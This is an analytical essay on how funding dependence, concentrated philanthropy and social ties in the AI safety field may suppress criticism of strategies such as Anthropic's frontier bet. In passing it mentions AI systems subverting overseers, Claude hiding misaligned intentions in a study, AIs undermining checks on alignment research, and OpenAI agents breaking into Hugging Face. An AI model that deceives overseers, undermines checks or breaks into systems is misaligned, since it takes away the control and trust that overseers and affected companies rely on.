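# Funding dependence, social ties and independent criticism within AI safety

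## The question and the organisations involved

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including humanity losing control of them. AI companies employ many of the people who work on this. Outside the companies, a handful of philanthropic funders pay for much of the work, and funders, researchers and company staff have often worked together or know each other socially. The question is whether these ties make people less willing to say that a leading organisation's plan is wrong.

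Suppose a researcher works at a nonprofit with a dozen staff, and one foundation supplies most of its budget. After a year of work, she comes to think that a strategy the foundation has long supported will not do what its supporters expect. She could publish the argument in full, publish a softer version, send it privately to the foundation's staff, or drop it and write about something else. Her group's next grant application is due in the spring, and a few of the people who will read it are her friends. These circumstances do not determine what she will do, or whether she is right about the strategy.

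### What counts as a strategy

A strategy here is a plan for reaching a future in which advanced AI goes well, together with the assumptions the plan depends on. Criticising a strategy is harder than finding a flaw in an experiment, because a colleague can rerun an experiment, while a strategy rests on guesses about the technology, how companies and governments will behave under pressure, and what would have happened if nobody had tried it.

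Outsiders might want to test the strategy of having safety-minded people build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The main example is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that the worst problems may appear only in near-human-level systems, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence of danger would also have to come from large models. It conceded that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

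The argument depends heavily on "regardless". A critic would ask how much faster AI arrives because such a company exists, and whether the company would put safety first when that cost it real money. Some supporters raise the same points. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from the field's largest funder to the company. He judged Anthropic good for the world in expectation, because a frontier developer can demonstrate alarming model behaviour, set industry norms and argue credibly for regulation, and he thought this outweighed its contribution to the race. But he was less sure than he wanted to be. He distrusted any case for Anthropic that relied on it doing these things at crippling commercial cost, and he noted that comparing the world with and without the company means guessing what all its staff would otherwise do.

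Another strategy ties a company's safeguards to its models' capabilities. The developer tests each model, and if the results exceed a set threshold, it must have stronger protections in place before going further. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, prototyped this approach, and many AI developers have since adopted policies based on it. In 2023, Anthropic announced plans for public commitments of this kind and for evaluation by an independent organisation. It has since revised its policy, and Carlsmith lists the revision among the reasons people in AI safety have criticised the company. Anthropic now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anyone assessing this approach would want to know whether the tests catch a dangerous ability in time, and what happens when a threshold becomes expensive to honour.

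Another plan is to have AI do the alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably behave as their developers intend. Carlsmith spent much of a year writing up the most promising version he could find. He concludes that either humanity gets lucky, or it must "get the AIs to solve the problem for us". The systems doing the research would be new and poorly understood. Their output would become harder to check, and some of them might try to undermine the checking. Researchers would be under commercial and geopolitical pressure, and could not learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most. Carlsmith thinks better of the plan than some prominent critics do, but still calls it "nowhere near good enough".

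Saying that a funder "backs" one of these strategies can overstate its commitment to that strategy. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it has no single theory of change for AI and spreads its bets. He warned his staff against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. A funder's grants can still favour one strategy, whatever its staff believe. Berger also reported that some of his longest-serving staff on big-picture AI strategy had left in 2025, and he named METR and Forethought, another research organisation, as good homes for such work, which Coefficient could support in some cases. Some of the people best equipped to test the funder's thinking may therefore be people it funds.

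### The organisations

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and older sources use that name. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple work closely with Coefficient on their giving. Many outsiders treated Coefficient and Good Ventures as the same organisation. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* calls that a fair assumption given Coefficient's origins, though no longer quite true. Other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health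 and farm animals as well as AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Outside evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, assess the applications. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names recommenders, some of whom work on AI risk themselves. The fund also offers matching pledges, under which Tallinn promises to match other donors' gifts, partly to make grantees more independent.

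Tallinn invests in AI and also funds work on its dangers. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, but he told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* that he was of two minds about it. He welcomed a safety-focused company, but said "this is proliferation". Moskovitz took part in the same round, according to an EA Forum entry on Anthropic.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds through which they can give. It is separate from Coefficient, but Coefficient Giving (2025) lists Longview among the donor advisers to which it gave early general support.

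METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Its donors include Longview's pooled funds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to it. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it access to models and large amounts of free usage.

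Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is best known for "AI control", meaning ways of getting useful work from an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. It collaborated with Anthropic on a study in which Claude sometimes hid misaligned intentions, and it advises both Anthropic and Google DeepMind on risks from misaligned systems. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were among its early backers, according to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*.

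OpenAI makes ChatGPT. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI partly because they thought it gave too little attention to safety. The two companies now compete to build the most capable models.

Many people at these funders and nonprofits, and some at the companies, came to this work through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Their roles have overlapped for years. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports on a round of grants from the movement's Long-Term Future Fund, which had received money from Tallinn. Evan Hubinger co-wrote that report, and Carlsmith mentions him in 2025 as working on safety at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, one of the strategy staff who left Coefficient, is now at METR.

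### Three claims that people run together

To conclude from all this that the field cannot criticise itself, a reader would need separate evidence for each of three claims: that dependence exists, that it changes what people say, and that the change leaves serious errors uncorrected.

Grant databases, staff lists and investment records can help show whether dependence exists, but a large grant alone does not establish it. Funding dependence is the share of an organisation's income that it would lose, and could not soon replace, if one funder left. A nonprofit that gets 80% of its money from one foundation may be fairly secure if other donors would step in within a month, while another that gets 30% from a donor nobody could replace may have to lay people off.

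No such record can show that dependence changes what people say. That would require comparing what researchers publish with what they believe, or with what they would publish if their income came from elsewhere. The researcher with the spring deadline might publish in full and lose nothing. A colleague who is just as dependent might praise the same strategy out of long-held belief rather than fear, and that belief may be why the foundation hired or funded him.

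Carlsmith's post illustrates how hard it is to tell from a single text whether financial dependence restrained its author. Before publishing it, he sent it to the communications staff of both his old employer and his new one, Anthropic, where he was about to start earning a salary and, in time, equity. Yet he wrote that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. A reader could cite these statements as proof that dependence did not restrain him, but could not tell from the post whether he left anything out.

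Readers discussed the same problem in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. An Anthropic employee who holds equity wrote that its value barely affects his decisions when he argues internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that failing to notice an influence is weak evidence of its absence. Nobody in the exchange disputed that he had a financial interest, but they disagreed about how it affected his judgement. The employee thought that his social surroundings and his secure, high-status job biased him far more.

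Suppose, though, that the researcher does soften her paper for fear of losing the grant. This self-censorship shows that dependence changed what one person said, but not that a serious error survived as a result. She may be wrong about the strategy. Somebody with other funding may publish the same argument a month later, or the foundation's staff may hear it from her over lunch and change course. To show that her silence did damage, one would have to find a serious error and show that the missing criticism would probably have led someone to fix it. A failed strategy does not prove that anyone kept quiet, either, since fields whose critics speak freely also make mistakes, sometimes because the evidence that would have exposed them did not yet exist.

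### Funders, companies and shared assumptions

Independent criticism here means published testing of an organisation's strategy by people whose income, access and standing do not depend on that organisation. This excludes private advice, even when it is frank, because others cannot check it or build on it. Disagreement alone is not testing; the critic must also set out what would have to be true for the strategy to work and look for evidence on each point. A critic may be independent of one organisation but not of another. For example, a group that depends on Tallinn's funding might be well placed to criticise Coefficient but badly placed to criticise a company in which Tallinn has invested. The definition does not imply that dependent people are wrong or that independent people are well informed.

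The pressure on a critic depends on whom she criticises. Criticising a funder puts her next grant at risk, and if she has no other source of money, she and her colleagues could lose their jobs.

An AI company that doesn't fund a critic may still have access and jobs to withhold. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company supplied non-public information through internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Without such access, an evaluator's judgement is much less useful. AI companies are also potential employers that pay well. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the big AI companies. Carlsmith also worries that the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic may affect people's willingness to speak out against it.

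Critics can question the field's shared assumptions without naming any organisation. Two such assumptions are that powerful AI will arrive whatever any one developer does, and that AI systems can do much of the alignment research. Questioning them requires no access that a company could revoke, but the critic risks her standing with the peers who review her work, recommend her for grants and decide whom to take seriously. People who learned the subject from the same colleagues may also not notice that they have assumed anything. Such criticism usually ends up applying to particular organisations. Anyone who argues that powerful AI is not coming regardless also rejects the premise of Anthropic's bet, and with it part of the case for any grant that relied on the same premise.

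## How dependence could suppress criticism in theory

The researcher with the spring deadline might withhold her criticism because she is afraid of losing the grant. Criticism can also be absent for reasons other than fear. The foundation may have funded her group because its members already agreed with the strategy, or it may have paid for work on other questions, so she never examined the strategy. She may also like the people who designed it. Each of these causes leaves different evidence.

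### Four channels

People may censor a criticism they believe even if nobody threatens them. They weigh the harm that publishing it would do them against the benefit, most of which would go to other people. If the harm looks larger, they soften the paper or show it only to friends, and the funder may never learn of the criticism. If this is common, people should be harsher when publishing would not hurt them, either because they are writing anonymously or because they have left the field or found other funding.

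Harsher criticism from people who have left or who write anonymously is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. People often leave because they disagree, so departing critics would be harsher than those who stay even if everyone spoke freely. Anonymous writers can exaggerate without facing consequences. A better test would follow one person through a change of funder and compare what they published with what they had written privately beforehand.

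Funders can reduce criticism through a selection effect, even if no researcher hides their views. Suppose a foundation gets ten applications, five from people who think its strategy is sound and five from people who doubt it. Staff who believe in the strategy will tend to find the first five more promising. The winners hire assistants, publish and train newcomers, and some years later most full-time researchers in the area have always believed in the strategy. They would say the same in a confidential survey as they do in print. Detecting the effect would require checking what researchers believed before they received grants and what the rejected applicants thought.

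Funders can suppress criticism through agenda-setting, by influencing which questions get studied. A foundation that pays for tests of dangerous capabilities may get honest and even damning papers about those tests, while nobody has the money to ask whether testing is the right plan. Bravo and Elliott, in *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, list "distraction" among the things that shape research agendas in industry-funded science. A question's neglect doesn't prove that funding is the cause, since the question may be intractable or dull. It would be stronger evidence if work on the question appeared soon after a new funder offered to pay for it.

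Friendships and career hopes could suppress criticism even where no grant is at stake. A critic may stay silent because she fears losing a friendship or a job offer. She may also read a friend's plan more charitably than a stranger's, and so never form the criticism. Either mechanism would likely make her milder about organisations where she has friends or hopes to work, even if her funder changed.

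| Channel | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | Harsher criticism from anonymous or departing people; a change of tone when someone's funding changes | Confidential views that match published ones |
| Selection effect | Sincere agreement even in private; views that predate the grant; more doubters among rejected applicants | The same spread of views among funded and rejected applicants |
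| Agenda-setting | Frank conclusions on funded topics and little work on others; topics that shift when funders' priorities do | Plenty of work on questions no funder asked about |
| Social cost | Milder criticism of friends' organisations and hoped-for employers, whoever pays the critic | Equal severity towards friends and strangers |

### Why four funders may be no safer than one

How much a critic has to fear from her funders depends partly on how much of her group's budget each one supplies. In an example with invented numbers, a group closes if it loses more than half its budget. Small donors who never leave supply 20% of the budget, and large funders supply the rest. Each large funder has a 5% chance of leaving if the group publishes a critical paper.

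With one large funder at 80%, the group closes whenever that funder leaves, so the risk is 5%. If four funders give 20% each instead, the group can survive losing two of them, so it closes only if at least three leave. If they decide independently, the chance that exactly three leave is 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95, or 0.0475%, and the chance that all four leave is about 0.0006%. The total is about 0.05%, roughly a hundredth of the risk with one large funder.

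If the four copy one another's judgement, so that they all stay or all leave together, the risk is back to 5%. If each decides separately but any one departure frightens off the other three, the group closes whenever at least one leaves, and the risk rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If the funders act as one on only a tenth of occasions, the risk is about 0.54%, roughly eleven times what it would be if they always decided independently. The number of funders matters less than their independence. Two independent funders who each provided 40% of the group's funding would expose it to a 0.25% risk, while eight who copied one another and each provided 10% would expose it to a 5% risk.

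A critic may also fear a funding loss that doesn't close the organisation. The expected loss is 4% of the budget whether there is one large funder or four independent ones, but the group with four is more likely to lose some money. If the 20% it loses pays the critic's salary, she could lose her job even though the organisation survives. She also acts on the risk she perceives, which may be far from the real one. Grant records can supply the funding shares for this calculation, but not the chance that a funder leaves or the degree to which funders copy each other. Having more independent funders also creates the unilateralist's curse, which belongs in the discussion of remedies.

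Funders can copy one another without being lazy or timid. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of research on how networks affect belief, illustrates this process, which economists call an information cascade, with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person in turn privately draws three marbles, then announces which colour she thinks is more common in the bag. Suppose the first three people all say "red" and the fourth draws two blues and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so her marbles and the fourth person's together include at least as many reds as blues. The other two announcements are further evidence for red. The fourth person therefore says "red" too, and so does everyone after her, however many blues they draw.

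Grant refusals could form an information cascade, in which people see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Three refusals may then contain little more information than one, yet a fourth funder who knows of them and has mild doubts of her own about a troublesome group will reasonably turn it down too. Funders of AI safety can ask each other for reasons, which should help if the reasons they get are the real ones. Zollman reports that groups in laboratory experiments waste information much as the theory predicts, though some individuals act on their own evidence, which benefits those who decide after them.

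### Holman and Bruner on selection without corruption

A second funder that rewards success can also end up repeating the first funder's choices. Holman and Bruner reach this result in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) by studying a medical disaster.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks and makes the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method. The companies also convened a conference on how regulators should judge the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended but did not present. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs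 made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had held his views before the companies hired him, and Holman and Bruner do not think he was a hack. They argue that the companies could bias the whole community without corrupting anyone because researchers started with diverse views, the profession rewarded productivity, and the companies could choose whom to fund. In their own case, though, self-censorship may have worked alongside selection. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts, which gave any colleague who noticed a reason to keep quiet.

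To isolate the effect of selection, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whom money cannot influence. Each repeatedly chooses between giving no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. They share results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. But their methods differ, so each researcher has her own rate of recording a "success", drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and her replacement adopts the methods of an existing researcher. Newcomers are more likely to learn from researchers who run more trials.

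A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods flatter the drug by more than a set margin. These researchers influence their peers more and train more of the newcomers. The community settles on the right answer less often, and the more the company pays, the less often it does so. If everyone uses the same method, the company has nobody to select and the effect disappears. (Diversity was no blessing here even without the company. Holman and Bruner found that a moderate spread of methods was enough to lead many simulated communities astray.)

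They next added an independent public funder that supports the most productive researchers. This made things worse, because company money had helped its recipients become productive enough to qualify. The public funder helped only when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. A new donor who chooses AI safety groups by their track records could make the same mistake, since a group's record depends partly on who paid for its staff.

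The model fits AI safety imperfectly. The simulated company knows exactly how biased each researcher is, whereas a foundation has to guess from applications and conversations. The company also profits from one particular answer, unlike many philanthropic funders, though Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic. But selection could also occur without a profit motive, if funders sincerely believed in a strategy and let that belief guide their grants. AI safety may be worse off than cardiology in one respect, because no randomised trial can test a strategy for building superintelligence. In cardiology, a trial that counted deaths eventually exposed the drugs' harm, and company-funded researchers helped to lead it.

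### Zollman on settling too early

Researchers who know each other well may also agree too soon, even if every one of them reports everything she finds. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They give it probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better. The two optimists try it, and by bad luck both get slightly discouraging results. After all four share what they know, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them now thinks the new treatment is more likely to be better, so they stop testing it. They will never discover their mistake, because further work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, she would still have put the probability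 at about 0.56 and run another experiment.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, 10,000 times each. Researchers who shared results only with their two neighbours in a circle found the better option more often than researchers who shared with everyone, but they took longer. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few researchers, so someone elsewhere keeps testing the unpopular option.

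*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the simulations with other settings and found that sparse networks have an advantage only when there are few researchers, little data per round and nearly equal options. In the original simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. With six researchers, raising the better option's success rate to 51% cut the sparse network's advantage to about 2%, and at 53% the advantage had effectively gone. Because researchers rarely know whether these conditions hold, Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation". Zollman's later review agrees that diversity helps on hard problems and matters little on easy ones.

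AI strategy looks like a hard problem in this sense, because few people work on it and the evidence is ambiguous and slow to arrive. If everyone in a close-knit field gives up on a strategy, they also stop learning how well it would have worked. But Zollman's researchers can repeat an experiment until they find the truth, whereas a strategy for advanced AI may get only one serious try. His groups also need more time to become more accurate, and the added accuracy isn't worth the delay if powerful AI is close.

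The researchers in Zollman's model also exchange results on equal terms, whereas a large funder talks to nearly everyone it funds. In other models he reviews, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts. This gives the best-connected members disproportionate influence over the group's opinion, and in two experiments group estimates did lean towards the initial guesses of people with more connections. This is harmless if the best-connected people also have the best judgement, but that is hard for people inside the network to establish.

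Researchers agree sincerely under both early settling and selection. But selected researchers agreed before they joined, while those in Zollman's model began with different views and converged after talking.

### Loury on why loyal members keep quiet

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), the economist Glenn Loury considers how people who have a criticism decide whether to voice it. He argues that listeners use what someone says to infer what kind of person would say it. He assumes that the people most faithful to a community's values are mostly the ones who most want to remain in good standing, and that the community excludes people who speak in ways that offend those values. Under these assumptions, offensive speech is evidence of disloyalty, because loyal members have more to lose by it. Loyal members who have doubts know this and stay silent, which makes offensive speech even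 stronger evidence of disloyalty.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly published criticism can become a sign that its author dismisses the dangers of AI. A hundred researchers share the same doubt about a safety strategy. Ninety care about the dangers and ten think they are imaginary. Nine of the ninety publish the doubt, as do eight of the ten. A reader who knows only that an author published it should put the chance that the author dismisses the dangers at 8 in 17, or 47%, compared with 10% for the whole group. If six of the nine then stop publishing because they see how readers view them, the chance rises to 8 in 11, or 73%.

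Loury's best example is also about a strategy. In the 1980s, American campaigners against apartheid wanted trade sanctions on South Africa. Helen Suzman had fought apartheid for decades and thought sanctions would do more harm than good, but by Loury's account American activists did not take her seriously because the most prominent advocate of that view was the South African government. This is one economist's reading of a bitter political fight, and he offers no data for it. Still, an AI safety researcher who doubts that a popular safety strategy will achieve anything could be in a similar position, because people who think the whole subject is science fiction share her doubts.

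In his Stanford lecture *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury (2026) describes the decision to speak as depending on the chance of persuading the audience and the harm of being taken for the wrong kind of person. Loury doesn't give a formula, but in symbols someone speaks if p × B > q × C, where p is the chance of persuading people, B is the value she puts on persuading them, q is the chance that they misjudge her, and C is the harm that would do her. He expects self-censoring communities to show certain habits of style, such as moral preambles before factual claims and appeals to "complexity" where a writer should name a cause. These habits are poor evidence of self-censorship on their own, because some subjects are complex and some people write like that about everything.

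Whether this applies to AI safety depends on which statements the field punishes. Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic suggests that not everyone who expresses bleak opinions about the state of the field is expelled from it. People might still be punished for claiming that a particular company has made things worse or that a funder wasted a decade of grants, but the theory alone can't establish whether they are.

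In Loury's account, listeners also have to guess at a speaker's values. In a small field, people who have worked together for ten years often know each other's values already. A well-connected researcher can then criticize harshly without anyone questioning her values, while a newcomer saying the same things takes a real risk. Social ties would therefore protect established critics, though Suzman's experience suggests that this protection has limits.

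### The case that ties help

Loury also gives part of the opposing theory. He argues that people accept unwelcome observations more readily from someone who shares their values, because they don't suspect her of steering them toward an outcome they wouldn't want. He cites Crawford and Sobel's (1982) result that a speaker conveys more information the more closely she and her listener agree about how to use it. If a funder and a researcher both want to prevent a catastrophe, the researcher has little reason to slant her report and the funder has little reason to discount it.

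A foundation's staff can have reason to discourage criticism even when the foundation would benefit from it. A drug company can make money from a drug that doesn't work, but a foundation only loses time on a strategy that doesn't work. A foundation that wants results should therefore seek out people who can tell it early that its strategy is failing, not punish them. But when a criticism is right, it embarrasses the officer who recommended the grant, and that officer may also review the critic's next application.

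Close ties make it easier to be frank in private. Telling a friend over dinner that her programme is failing takes some nerve, but she can answer at once and nobody has to defend a position in front of an audience. Loury also expects more candour in private than in public, but he regards the gap as a symptom, because when people say one thing in private and another in print, anyone who hears only the public version is worse informed. A foundation may learn what it needs to know while its other grantees, rival funders and governments go on treating the strategy as sound.

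Insiders' criticism is often better than outsiders' because insiders know which experiments failed and what the plan is supposed to achieve. An outsider may spend months refuting something nobody believes. Discussion among people who know the subject can also correct errors, depending on how they communicate. Zollman describes a model by Borg and colleagues in which the value of communication depends on whether researchers pass on arguments against their own current position. In an earlier paper, *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012), he found that more contact can bring a group closer both to agreement and to the truth, but does not always do so.

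The optimists are right only if private criticism reaches people with the power to act and sometimes changes what they do. If they are right, there should be programmes that a foundation closed or redirected after grantees objected, and grantees who object should keep their funding about as often as similar groups that do not. Their view also requires that little depends on outsiders hearing the criticism.

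The pessimists are right only if two conditions hold. First, researchers are withholding well-founded doubts, or funders are leaving out people who would have had them. Second, private conversation and critics with other income don't make up for the missing criticism.

Funding dependence could suppress some criticisms more than others, even when a grantee and her foundation share the same aims. If she tells the foundation that an experiment is badly designed, she can expect thanks and perhaps the money to run it again. If she says the foundation should stop funding that whole line of work, she is arguing for an end to her own job and probably those of several friends. Shared aims protect her least when she makes this second criticism, and the foundation may have the most to lose by not hearing it.

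## Records of money and relationships

Before telling her foundation to stop funding her whole line of work, a grantee would want to know who else might pay for it. Grant totals and tax filings give part of the answer, but investment records show that some of the other funders own shares in the companies she might criticise.

### One funder's share

A public digest from mid-2026, written mainly for people seeking AI safety grants, estimates how much each funder gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. Its compiler calls the numbers a rough summary and says many are best guesses. The percentages here are calculated from those estimates.

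| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 5% | 50 | 3% |

Coefficient supplied almost three quarters of the listed money in 2025. Economists measure such concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A single supplier scores 10,000, and ten equal ones score 1,000. The 2025 list scores about 5,400, nearly all of it from Coefficient. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is a little under two for 2025. The 2026 list scores about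 3,800, equivalent to between two and three.

In May 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them" (quoted in the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, 2026). His description resembles what economists call a monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer. Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, which may have influenced his view, but the funding totals support it.

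The estimates for small funders could be badly wrong without changing Coefficient's share much. Leaving out every funder that gave less than $30 million in 2025 raises that share only to 76%. The estimate for Coefficient itself matters far more, and it may well be too low because it counts only the grants Coefficient has published.

The forecast for 2026 is less certain. In Coefficient Giving's March letter, Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff who help to start new organisations have less time for existing ones. By May, Coefficient expected to make grants "in the neighborhood of $1 billion" for the year, according to a hiring notice. That sum is presumably for AI alone, since its giving across all causes had already passed $1 billion in 2025. If Coefficient gave AI safety only $400 million again and other funders gave as much as forecast,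 its share would drop to 34%. The compiler also extrapolated the Longview figure, by doubling six months' growth in a running total on Longview's website.

Some money appears on the list twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and another of the small funders gives through Manifund, an online grants platform. The compiler thinks such overlaps barely affect the totals, but they matter more to someone counting alternatives to Coefficient. Lightcone Commons opened in 2026, and its first money came from existing funders, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. It might still judge applications differently from Coefficient, so a group that Coefficient rejects can try again there, though partly for the same donors' money.

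The list also leaves out governments and the AI companies' in-house research. One history of the field, which draws on grant and publication data, found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, with public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU paying for work. If that still held in 2025, Coefficient provided at most 36% of combined government and philanthropic funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient's share at 30 to 40% of all tracked funding since 2017. This is weaker support than it looks, because the article gives $336 million both as Coefficient's AI safety total and as its giving to all causes since 2011. Coefficient gave more than that in 2025 alone.

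Government money may not help the grantee much. A public institute that pays for technical research may have no programme for testing a private foundation's strategy. Some public money also isn't separate from Coefficient's. The US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

The same article cites a review that found only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them junior. According to Coefficient's hiring notice, one new recruit would direct more than $30 million in the first year, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives in total. A researcher who falls out with one grantmaker may therefore lose access to more money than most other funders have.

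### Groups that rely on one funder

A funder's share of the field's total funding is weak evidence of where any particular group gets its money, because that group may get most of it from one of the smaller funders.

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a widely signed statement on existential risk from AI, received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices. Journalists who cover the field can depend on the same donors. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder, for example.

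Coefficient Giving has funded other groups almost from their start. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. The programme became MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work in the field. Coefficient considers the grant one of its best early ones, and says that MATS alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies.

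Coefficient is now doing more of this deliberately. In 2026 it described a shift towards "strategy-driven creation of new grantees", in which its staff look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them. This may be a good way to get neglected work done, but the new groups start with no other funder, and their founders probably share Coefficient's view of what is missing. The selection effect and agenda-setting would then both shape a group before it had published anything that could be censored.

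Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to tax filings reported in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. The filings don't name its donors, but Open Philanthropy's grants database lists roughly $25 million in grants to Redwood over the years.

The filings don't establish that a funder withdrew its support. American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor commits to it, so a group can still be well funded by a grant when its next filing shows almost no revenue. Redwood also may not have sought new funding, since its reserves at the end of 2024 could cover more than two further years at that year's rate of spending.

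By September 2026 Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient, more than all the earlier grants in the database combined. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that Redwood "runs on" this grant. Spread over three years, it would come to $12 million a year, about four times what Redwood spent in 2024.

Whether Redwood could replace that sum depends on the other funders' budgets. In 2025, $12 million was a fifth of Longview's AI safety giving and about a third of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, and it seems unlikely that either would have given so much to one group at short notice. It would be only 3 or 4% of what the digest expects Longview to give in 2026. If that forecast is right, Longview's growth alone made Redwood less dependent on Coefficient in 2026, because Longview could then afford to replace the money.

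### Shares in AI companies

Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose money is behind the two best-known funders, did not make their fortunes in AI, but both were early investors in Anthropic. The company raised $124 million in its first large funding round in May 2021. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is also an observer on its board.

Reports of the 2021 round don't show how much of his stake either man has kept. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At that valuation, even a 0.1% stake would be worth $1.5 billion, nearly four times the total AI safety grants that Coefficient published for 2025.

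A funder with such a stake has a financial reason to want Anthropic to succeed. A grantee who thinks the company should not exist might wonder how her funder would react if she published that view. But if the funder plans to give the money away, a fall in the shares would reduce his future grants without threatening his home. He may also care more about the danger from AI than about the money. The stake could also affect criticism of rivals. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI then brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Redwood's largest funder gets most of its money from an investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. If that tie had any effect, it might make Redwood harsher on OpenAI.

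Anthropic's founders may soon be much bigger donors than Moskovitz or Tallinn. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June, by which time its valuation was $965 billion. At the listing price, the pledges came to $112 billion, and the 5% of shares that Anthropic plans to put into a Public Benefit Fund would be worth about $75 billion.

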